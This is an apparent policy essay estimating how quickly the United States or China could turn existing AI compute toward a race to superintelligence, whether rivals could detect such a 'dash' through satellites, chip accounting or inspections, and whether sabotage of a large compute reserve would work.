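The most serious limitation of the statistical studies is that they cover countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach stop counting a country as latent in the year it builds its first bomb, and Fuhrmann and Kreps look only at attacks on countries that had none. Neither study shows what a latent capability does for a country that already has nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do. Both can already punish an attack on their territory, so neither needs a reserve of chips to deter one, which is the purpose latency served in Japan or Iran. The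 finding that applies best to compute is that restrained latent states discouraged their rivals from arming, because a compute reserve could help mainly by discouraging a dash.

Differences in power may also matter. *Unfair fights* extends standard models of why countries go to war and concludes that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts much stronger. A rising country that is catching up with an equal is less dangerous than people have long assumed. Israel was far stronger than Syria when it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and neither the United States nor China has such an advantage over the other. This is mildly reassuring, though a model built around armies and economies might not hold if one side expected AI to make it overwhelmingly stronger within months.

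Governments have occasionally considered attacking the nuclear facilities of countries that already had the bomb. Some prominent Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969. Neither country attacked. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed by a wide margin.

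Nuclear weapons seem to deter conventional attacks less reliably than they once did. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes how Ukraine smuggled short-range drones into Russia in cargo trucks and used them to attack air bases in June 2025. It argues that states and armed groups are increasingly willing to hit nuclear powers with conventional weapons. But Ukraine had already been invaded by Russia, and Iraq was already under American bombardment when it fired at Dimona. Neither had to decide whether the attack was worth starting a war, as Washington or Beijing would.

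Fuhrmann points out that nuclear latency offers little protection against a very fast threat. A country facing an attack like the 2003 US invasion of Iraq would need to be within days of having a bomb, or its government would fall first. Waltz raised much the same objection to virtual arsenals, and it applies equally to a compute reserve that its owner can't convert quickly enough.

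## How quickly existing compute could be turned to a dash

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute to convert as China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares come from customs records and count chips by destination. When Epoch AI counted chips by owner, it found that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025.

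Smuggling may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the Chinese government had taken every chip in the country, it would therefore have had only slightly more compute than OpenAI was using at the time.

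Both stocks have grown since. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the world total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If national shares stayed the same, the United States would have at least 36 million and China about 5 million. The Chinese figure is less certain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China's growth depends heavily on imports.

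### Where the spare compute is

Serving customers can take up a minority of a leading AI company's compute, which limits how much the company would gain by turning them away. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers. If research and training took the rest, dropping every customer would increase the compute spending available for them by less than half. The share spent on serving customers has fallen quickly. In 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports.

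Most of the reserve is therefore outside the leading laboratories. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 about half of Meta's went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show users. The United States had roughly 9 to 11.5 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, or 72% of the world's running chips. That is ten to thirteen times what OpenAI was using for research and training, so a government could leave half of the chips with their ordinary users and still give one project five or six times as much compute as OpenAI used for that work.

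This multiple may shrink. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everyone else. Within five years they have about 80%. A dash would then add little to what the two companies were already doing, because they would control most of the chips a government might give them.

No one has published a similar breakdown for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without something like a rule that sellers must identify their customers.

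### The steps of conversion

A government first needs legal authority over chips that belong to private companies. It would have to deal with only a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Issuing an order could take a day, but keeping it in force might be harder. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills by executive order in April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court struck the order down eight weeks later. A US company that objected to a dash might similarly get its chips back before the dash finished, whereas Chinese companies have no comparable court to turn to.

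The project then has to move its work onto the new chips. Copying a model to another data center is quick, but software written for one kind of chip may run badly or not at all on another. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software to decide which work should run where (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Building it took years of significant investment, according to the company's prospectus. A dash led by Anthropic could use that software from the first day. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips, so it would probably need time to adapt before it could make good use of Google's or Amazon's.

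China would have more trouble turning its existing compute to a dash. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. A Chinese dash that used every chip in the country would face this problem on a much larger scale.

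Joining several data centers into one would matter only for part of the work. Epoch AI finds that final training runs use a small share of a developer's research compute. At the Chinese company MiniMax, the share is about 12%, excluding its video models. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which can run at different sites without a fast connection between them. For the final run, an American project could probably use a single site. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has well over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also finds that the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

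China has no data center known to be as large as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, so China would have to link around fourteen such sites to equal Colossus 2. It has at least practiced linking data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, on the blog of a data-center services company, describes a network that connects 40 Chinese cities and is said to be 98% as efficient as a single data center. If that held for a frontier training run, the distance between sites would hardly matter, but the figure is promotional and such a run is unusually demanding.

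Finally, the project would have to keep its models from being stolen. A dash makes this harder, because it puts copies in more places and gives more people access to them. A government could save time by skipping security measures, but a rival that stole the model would catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

| Step | Likely duration | Best evidence |
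|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A day to issue an order, but weeks or months of uncertainty if owners go to court | The steel seizure of 1952 |
| Moving the work | Days on familiar chips, perhaps months on unfamiliar ones | Anthropic's software and DeepSeek's delay |
| Linking sites | No time for most experiments, unknown for a large training run | China's 40-city network |
| Securing models | Unknown | No public trial |
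| The research | Months or years, if it succeeds at all | No precedent |

Several of these steps can overlap, and a laboratory's own chips would keep working throughout. Running data centers already have their power, so electricity would do little to hinder conversion, but it limits how fast the reserve can grow. That limit affects Huawei's chips more, since Horinger needs about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centers do.

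### What compute cannot supply

The research is by far the most uncertain step, and it needs better algorithms as well as chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation each took to develop. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, which favors the country with more chips. But Barnett also concluded that limiting compute would probably not be enough to hold back algorithmic progress.

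Expertise is scarce too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) lists it among the constraints on the AI race and puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. If a government gave them ten times as many chips, they could run far more experiments, but they would not have ten times as many good ideas to try.

A dash also goes faster if it starts from a model near the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. In October the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, and the leading open-weight model came from the Chinese company Z.ai. These comparisons cover only released models, so China is further behind than they suggest if American companies have better unreleased ones.

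### AI that does the research

AI could make up for the shortage of researchers, and leading companies already use it this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, its AI, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, though this measures effort rather than results.

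If AI does a share f of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the research goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. That is only 1.35 times as fast when f is 26%, but 3 times at two-thirds and 10 times at 90%, so most of the acceleration comes late, as people's remaining share gets small. The speedup would be smaller in practice because AI takes time too, especially when it has to wait for experiments to finish. But a reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog points out that measures of this kind don't account for how AI changes what work a company chooses to do. Cheap AI labor might make it worthwhile to try a thousand ideas that no one would have paid people to try.

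AI-run research also makes the reserve more useful, because chips poorly suited to training can still run the models that do the research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once. No government could recruit that many researchers, but the agents would have to share the chips with the experiments they proposed.

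A government might not have to order any of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Ordinary competition may therefore lead AI companies to do much of the work of a dash beforehand.

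### Estimates for an American and a Chinese dash

A simple formula for breakout time combines the steps:

B = T + W ÷ g

T is the time needed to convert the chips, W is the time the remaining research would take at the leading American companies' present pace, and g is how many times faster the research goes during a dash. Assuming that no research happens during conversion slightly overstates B, since some would continue.

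Suppose the United States has two years of research left and China is seven months behind. Suppose also that conversion takes the United States two months and China three, and that a dash triples the American pace but only doubles the Chinese one, because China has fewer chips to add. The American breakout time is then 2 + 24 ÷ 3 = 10 months, and the Chinese one is 3 + 31 ÷ 2 = 18.5 months. Only the seven-month gap has much evidence behind it, and the other numbers are guesses chosen to find out which of them matter.

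The dasher's lead is the time the victim takes to notice, plus the victim's breakout time, minus the dasher's breakout time. If each side notices after two months, a US dash gives the United States a lead of 10.5 months. A Chinese dash gives China a lead of −6.5 months, meaning the United States would finish first despite starting later. The table shows how the lead changes as each input is varied separately.

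| Input changed | Values tried | Lead from a US dash (months) | Lead from a Chinese dash (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.5 | −6.5 |
| US conversion time | 1 to 6 months | 11.5 to 6.5 | −7.5 to −2.5 |
| Chinese conversion time | 1 to 6 months | 8.5 to 13.5 | −4.5 to −9.5 |
| China's distance behind | 4 to 12 months | 9 to 13 | −5 to −9 |
| Time to notice | 0 to 6 months | 8.5 to 14.5 | −8.5 to −2.5 |
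| Research remaining for the US | 12 to 48 months | 8.5 to 14.5 | −4.5 to −10.5 |
| US speed-up | 1.5 to 6 times | 2.5 to 14.5 | 1.5 to −10.5 |
| Chinese speed-up | 1 to 4 times | 26 to 2.8 | −22 to 1.3 |

The lead depends most on how much each country's research speeds up. Halving or doubling the Chinese speed-up moves the lead by about 23 months, and doing the same to the American one moves it by 12. No other input moves it by more than 6. A Chinese dash finishes first only if China's research speeds up far more than expected or America's speeds up far less, and even then China leads by just over a month. That would be enough if a one-month monopoly were decisive.

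Export controls affect the estimate mainly by changing the Chinese speed-up. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the sale would more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025. If the extra chips raised the Chinese speed-up from 2 to 3, the lead from a US dash would fall from 10.5 months to about 5, and a Chinese dash would finish only about a month behind the American response.

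Faster research on both sides also narrows the gap. If AI made both dashes four times as fast again, the American breakout time would be 4 months and the Chinese one just under 7. The lead from a US dash would then be about 5 months. Conversion would take up half of the American breakout time, up from a fifth, so a court case or a month spent rewriting software could matter a great deal. Legal and technical preparations that seem unimportant today would be among the most valuable parts of a reserve.

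### Whether there is a finishing line

All these estimates assume that the research ends at a definite point, when a state gains a decisive capability. People who expect an intelligence explosion have a reason to assume this, because AI that improved itself faster and faster could reach that point abruptly. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents may already show the early stages of such self-improvement. They also report that in a 2023 survey, more than half of the participating AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

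Mazarr, who expects gradual and uneven progress, thinks developers will probably need training methods beyond those behind today's language models. If so, whoever attempts a dash might use their chips on the wrong approach. He considers biology and strategic decision-making too complex and unpredictable for greater intelligence to bring proportional gains. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues similarly judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

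The two sides disagree less than it may seem. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so it could accelerate sharply while drug trials and factories continue at their usual pace. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research is some evidence for rapid change in AI research, but little evidence about trials or factories. Mathematics also changed quickly. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics papers on a leading preprint site acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI.

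If progress is this uneven, a state has a separate breakout time for each capability instead of a single B. It might be months from being able to cripple a rival's networks but many years from being able to find the rival's submarines. A dash for a narrow cyber capability could have a fairly clear endpoint, and could threaten the rival's data centers without the state needing any new factories.

In Mazarr's view, a dash for superintelligence as a whole has no clear end. The government would have to keep deciding whether to continue, without knowing whether another three months would bring anything decisive. Meanwhile, the chips would earn nothing. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so turning its customers away would have meant giving up nearly $4 billion a month at that company alone. A government that expected a sharp threshold within a year might consider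 the lost revenue well worth it, but one that expected gradual progress would have no obvious date on which to give the chips back.

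## Whether a rival could tell ordinary use from a dash

Deterrence and restraint both depend on rivals being able to tell when a dash has begun. A state can't match or sabotage a dash it hasn't noticed, and it won't trust another state's restraint if it can't verify it. A dash that used a latent reserve would start on chips that were already running, in buildings that foreign governments had known about for years.

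### Distinguishability and integration

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman argue that whether states manage to limit a weapon depends in large part on two properties of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

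| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Plants that make nuclear fuel | Cyber tools, satellites and AI |

States have reached agreements on technologies in the first three cells. Nuclear plants need intrusive inspections, which governments tolerate because an inspector at an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the army. Vaynman and Volpe call the last cell a "dead zone" for arms control and think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail for this reason.

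Compute fits the last cell well. The chips and buildings look the same before and after conversion, and training a better commercial model is much the same work as taking a step toward superintelligence. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that one cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and military programs at once. An inspector checking its workload could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its compute and where the bottlenecks are. A saboteur would want the same information, so inspections that helped a rival notice a dash sooner could also make the reserve easier to cripple.

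Vaynman and Volpe note that governments can make a technology's military uses easier to distinguish from its civilian ones. In the 1960s the superpowers launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, which happened to make the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI systems similarly distinguishable by giving them digital watermarks, separate chips or isolated networks.

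This might help an outsider tell an autonomous warship from a cargo vessel, but it would not reveal a dash by civilian engineers training unmarked models. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel is viable only if a state can't gain a massive advantage by reaching artificial general intelligence first, which is the advantage a government planning a dash would hope to gain.

### Katzke and Futerman's opposing claim

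Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same two properties and conclude that a superintelligence project would be "highly distinguishable" and not integrated with the economy. They agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, whose construction rivals could watch from space. No business or army would yet depend on the system, and a state could protect its secrets by keeping the training clusters separate from its military's computers.

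The argument is convincing for a country that must build its data centers first. The owner of a latent reserve has already built them for customers, so construction would no longer reveal a dash. Inspectors would also have to examine chips that many people depend on, even though no one yet depends on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training or better algorithms could make a project harder to distinguish. Much of the research in a dash could already run at separate sites.

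They also argue that verification doesn't have to be very good. They think the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. Even poor intelligence could provide that much confidence. But if a government believes that racing alone is worth 9, the threshold rises to 50%, so weak verification is least adequate for the states that most need watching.

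### Arnold's observability problem

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in the AI Frontiers essay that MAIM requires the superpowers to see rival projects more clearly than they are likely to. A government could miss a dash, perhaps because its spies never learned of a powerful new model design, and find out too late to respond. It could also sabotage a country that wasn't dashing. Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a nationwide cloud service.

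Arnold thinks MAIM's proponents rely too heavily on chips, compute and data centers, which are easier to watch than other sources of progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built for much less than American frontier models cost, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow a dozen or more laboratories, some with many sites, and might have very little time if progress suddenly sped up.

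Spying could make matters worse. An agent who can see how far a project has come can often steal its methods, so the owner has good reason to shut out even a rival that only wants reassurance. Each side may also spread false information to appear further behind than it is. Arnold thinks China finds spying easier for now, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate.

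Hendrycks and Khoja see poor intelligence as a problem of any race to superintelligence. They reply that, in most projections, rivals would have months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They also don't think deterrence requires a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be.

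The comparison between a dash and a cyberattack is weaker than it seems, because the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened during a dash. If a cyberattack blacked out half the country, everyone would know that something terrible had happened, even if they disagreed about whether it justified nuclear war.

### How often an alarm would be right

A calculation with invented numbers shows why false alarms could be common. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of dashing in any given year. Its rival's intelligence agencies would detect 80% of dashes, but would also report a dash in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, the agencies would catch 16 of 20 dashes and raise 98 false alarms in the other 980 years. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, would be right.

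| Situation | Chance of a dash | Dashes detected | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Quiet year, perfect detection | 2% | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| Quiet year, fewer false alarms | 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| Crisis | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |

Detecting every dash barely makes alarms more reliable, because nearly all errors come from the many years without a dash. Cutting the false alarm rate helps far more, but agencies usually do this by demanding stronger evidence, which makes them miss more dashes.

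How the rival responds to an alarm depends on the stakes. In the earlier condition for an attack, s × q × V > C, suppose again that sabotage works half the time and that the rival would lose 100 from a successful dash and 10 from attacking. An attack is then worthwhile if the chance of a successful dash is above 20%. If every dash would succeed, an alarm in a quiet year raises that chance to only 14%, so the rival waits. In a crisis the same alarm raises it to 47%, so attacking is worthwhile even though the alarm is more likely to be wrong than right.

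Covert sabotage requires even less certainty. A cyber operation that works one time in five and leaves the attacker worse off by only 1 is worthwhile when the chance of a dash is above 5%. In a quiet year, the rival would therefore wait for an alarm and then sabotage the data centers, and about six times in seven the target country would not be dashing.

A sensible government would look for a second source before acting. If another equally good source independently reported a dash in the same quiet year, the chance that the alarm was right would rise from 14% to 57%. But a satellite analyst and an informant may both be reacting to the same large purchase of chips, in which case the second report adds very little. Checking also takes time, during which any real dash would continue.

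### Where to draw the line

The rival also has to decide what counts as a dash. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Under the other four, the rival must be able and believably willing to carry out its threat, the threat must outweigh what the dasher hopes to gain, and the dasher must respond to incentives.

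Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, carried out by thousands of AIs, as a red line. MIRI thinks this is about as late as the line could be drawn. The step from acceptable software development to a decisive weapon might be so short that no one could detect it and respond in time. Developers could also approach the line gradually, without taking any single step that seemed to justify an attack. For example, Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads rose steeply over six months of 2026, but it would be hard to say in which month the Chinese government should have become alarmed.

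An earlier line based on what AI systems can do would stop much ordinary work, even if it were meant to stop only the dangerous work, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. A foreign government would also have to judge from a distance what a new model can do, when even its developers can't reliably predict this and may improve the model considerably after training.

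Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see without inspections. The state could threaten other assets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could develop gradually alongside deterrence and eventually support earlier red lines.

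MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals can see factories and large buildings far more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But a line at the concentration of compute could make the reserve a violation. The United States already has tens of millions of H100-equivalents, so a rival that adopted this line now would have to attack compute in ordinary commercial use or admit that it wouldn't enforce the line. The proposal therefore makes more sense as an agreement to reduce everyone's reserves than as a rule for countries that keep them.

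### What each method could reveal in 2026

Satellites are good at measuring how large a reserve is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The company reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Analysts can also estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units. This method gave 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and the published figure was 300.

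Satellites are much worse at showing what a finished data center is doing, because little outside it changes except the cars in the parking lot. Infrared images may show that the chips are running, but chips run for ordinary customers as well as during a dash. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it. Satellite images would therefore reveal a country building up its reserve but could easily miss the switch from ordinary use to a dash.

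Human sources could do better, since a dash would need many engineers who knew what they were working on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could use these three with relatively little preparation, but no one knows how well they would work against a government determined to keep a secret. Interviews and official whistleblower programs also need the other government's cooperation, which spying does not.

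Chip accounting compares the chips a country has acquired with those it can show are in declared data centers. It would mainly expose hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that detection becomes possible at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though that estimate comes from one analysis, and researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. xAI's Colossus is at least twenty times that size, so a dash that needed even one site that large would be hard to hide in secret buildings. But a dasher with a large reserve wouldn't need secret buildings. Chips could also report their own locations, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips are probably not secure enough to stop an owner from faking the reports.

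To catch a rival converting known chips for a dash, an inspector has to learn what the chips are computing. One method is to limit the speed of the connections between small groups of chips, because large training runs exchange far more data between chips than inference does. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated the two. Scher and colleagues include these limits in their draft treaty, along with inspectors who stay on site and a rule that owners switch off chips that can't be adequately verified. But AI systems can also do research by inference, so a dasher could still run huge numbers of automated researchers, though it would have trouble training the large model that their experiments led to.

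Another method is to record the data moving through a data center and repeat some of the computation on trusted machines to check whether the owner declared it honestly. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that recording devices at the boundary of a data center would cost less than 0.01% as much as the center itself. Monitoring traffic between the chips inside is much harder. In 2026, the hardware company Amodo was building a pilot system for repeating computations.

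| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | New construction and approximate power | Who is using the chips and for what | In use |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Plans, orders and research progress | Well-kept secrets | Available, but of uncertain reliability |
| Chip accounting | Missing chips and large hidden sites | Conversion at declared sites | Partial, with no international system |
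| On-site inspection | Changes in how known chips are used | Research disguised as ordinary inference | Experiments and pilots |

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in 2025 that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues think owners could probably evade monitoring of chips and their connections until researchers make substantial progress. So in 2026 a rival could see the compute reserve fairly well but relied mostly on spying to learn whether its owner had switched it from ordinary use to a dash.

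Superintelligence Strategy also proposes that AI help with inspections. An AI system could review records inside a data center and report only whether the owner had complied, without showing them to a foreign inspector. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that similarly let one party prove the result of a computation while keeping the data private. These methods could ease the conflict between detection and secrecy that puts AI in the dead zone.

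Daley is less hopeful, because better analysis also lets a rival infer more from whatever it receives. Even summary reports, combined with satellite pictures and hiring records, might reveal a laboratory's schedule. Owners would then share less, rivals would grow more suspicious and ask for more, and owners would worry more about spying. Even with better technology, the two sides would still have to agree on how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

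Slow negotiations would be especially harmful while compute is growing. In one version of Gan's model of a pause, cooperation can last only through month 18.9. Cheaper monitoring can extend that period considerably, but even a good inspection system might be ready too late.

### Whether a larger reserve hides a dash

The most obvious sign of a dash could be its effect on customers. If a government took every chip, cloud services would fail, prices would soar, and foreign intelligence agencies could learn of it from news reports. A smaller conversion might look like an ordinary shortage.

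Suppose a dash needs 3 million H100-equivalents. China, with a projected 5 million at the end of 2026, would have to take more than half of them from their current users. The United States, with about 36 million, would need only one in twelve. At its recent rate of growth, it adds 3 million in about two months, so it could supply a dash entirely from new chips without taking any from current users. A dash of a given size is therefore easier to hide in a larger reserve. China's tighter control over information partly offsets this disadvantage, since American employees and journalists could expose a secret project more easily than their Chinese counterparts.

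A large civilian reserve can also make rivals harder to alarm. If a large new data center opens every few months and nothing terrible follows, one more should cause little concern. That makes the mistake Arnold imagines about Chinese chips less likely. But analysts who have learned to ignore large clusters may also ignore one that is being used for a dash.

In the quiet-year example, suppose familiarity halves both the false alarm rate and the chance of detecting a dash. Then 14% of alarms are still correct, but the agencies miss 12 dashes out of 20 instead of 4. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer mistaken attacks in ordinary years. But a government that knew it would probably miss a dash might stop waiting for evidence and judge its rival by the size of the reserve alone.

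The owner could reduce this danger by making conversion more visible. It might do its frontier training at a few declared sites and limit the connections between chips everywhere else, so that using those chips for a large training run would require weeks of rewiring. Outsiders could then learn something from the equipment's location and layout, as they can with missile silos. The owner would lose some flexibility in ordinary business and be slower to match a rival's dash.

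## Whether sabotage would work against a large reserve

A rival that notices a dash could try to stop it by attacking either the project, meaning the models and training runs at a few sites, or the whole reserve, meaning every chip the owner could turn to instead. These targets are the same if a country has only enough chips for one project, but a country with many more can lose its main site and continue at another. The rival must then settle for a short delay or attack far more places, with a much greater risk of war.

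### How much a rival would have to destroy

Suppose a country has S chips and a dash needs N of them. To leave too few for the dash, a rival must destroy more than S − N chips. The table assumes, as in the earlier example, that a dash needs 3 million H100-equivalents, and it uses the stocks projected for the end of 2026.

| Owner's stock | Chips the rival must destroy | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
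| 5 million (China) | 2 million | 40% |
| 10 million | 7 million | 70% |
| 36 million (United States) | 33 million | 92% |

The American stock is about seven times the size of the Chinese one, but a rival would have to destroy more than sixteen times as many chips in the American stock as in the Chinese one. This assumes that the owner can convert every surviving chip. If the United States could convert only half of them, the rival would still need to destroy 30 million chips, or 83% of the American stock.

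N also grows as the leading companies take up more of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's example, two companies end up with about 80% of it. A country whose compute was this concentrated would have an enormous number of chips but few to spare, so it would struggle to recover from an attack on its main projects.

An attack might even give the project more chips than it had before. Suppose an American company is using 4 million of the country's 36 million chips when a rival destroys half of the country's total. The government then takes over half of the remaining 18 million and gives them to the company, which now has 9 million. A president who tried this without such an attack might lose in court, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills, but judges and voters would probably be more willing to accept it after an attack on American soil.

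Spare chips can't replace a lost model or lost staff. A project that kept its only copy of a model at the damaged site might lose months of work, and one that lost its staff would be set back further. Storing copies at other sites costs little, but it increases the risk of theft.

### The dispute over how easy sabotage is

MAIM depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call the "relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project". Wildeford and Delaney doubt sabotage would be so easy. A nuclear warhead is almost certain to devastate its target, whereas no one has tried to stop a frontier AI project by force. Cyberattacks alone might not be enough. The owner could rebuild a ruined data center or move training elsewhere, and better methods of distributed training would make the project less dependent on any one site.

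They think this uncertainty also weakens the threat of sabotage. A government that isn't confident its attack would work can't easily persuade anyone that it would risk a war to carry it out. Even a cyberattack may carry a high risk of war, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja point to weaknesses they see in today's projects: exposed buildings, lax security and a fragile chip supply. These are good reasons to think a rival could disrupt a leading project, but weaker reasons to think it could disrupt the reserve. Many ordinary data centers are neither especially large nor close to the frontier, and cutting off new chips doesn't affect those already running.

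Their stronger answer is that sabotage doesn't have to stop a rival's project permanently. MAIM is meant to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement. If Hendrycks and Khoja are also right that rivals would have months or years to respond, a rival could attack more than once. The value of sabotage therefore depends on how long a delay an attack could cause and whether the rival could repeat the attack.

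A reader who defended MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney also suggested that states that want to stay vulnerable to each other could agree to keep their compute centralized. That would undo much of the protection in the table, but the owner of the larger reserve would give up more. The same reader said that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage, because the gap between the two countries' AI is what threatens a rival. A large reserve gives no protection against theft, but it does limit what the thief gains. Delaney notes in his review for IAPS that China might not be able to compete even with the same models if it had far fewer chips to run them on.

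Delaney's review is less skeptical than his essay with Wildeford. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70%. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The estimates are personal judgments, and he notes that they affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response.

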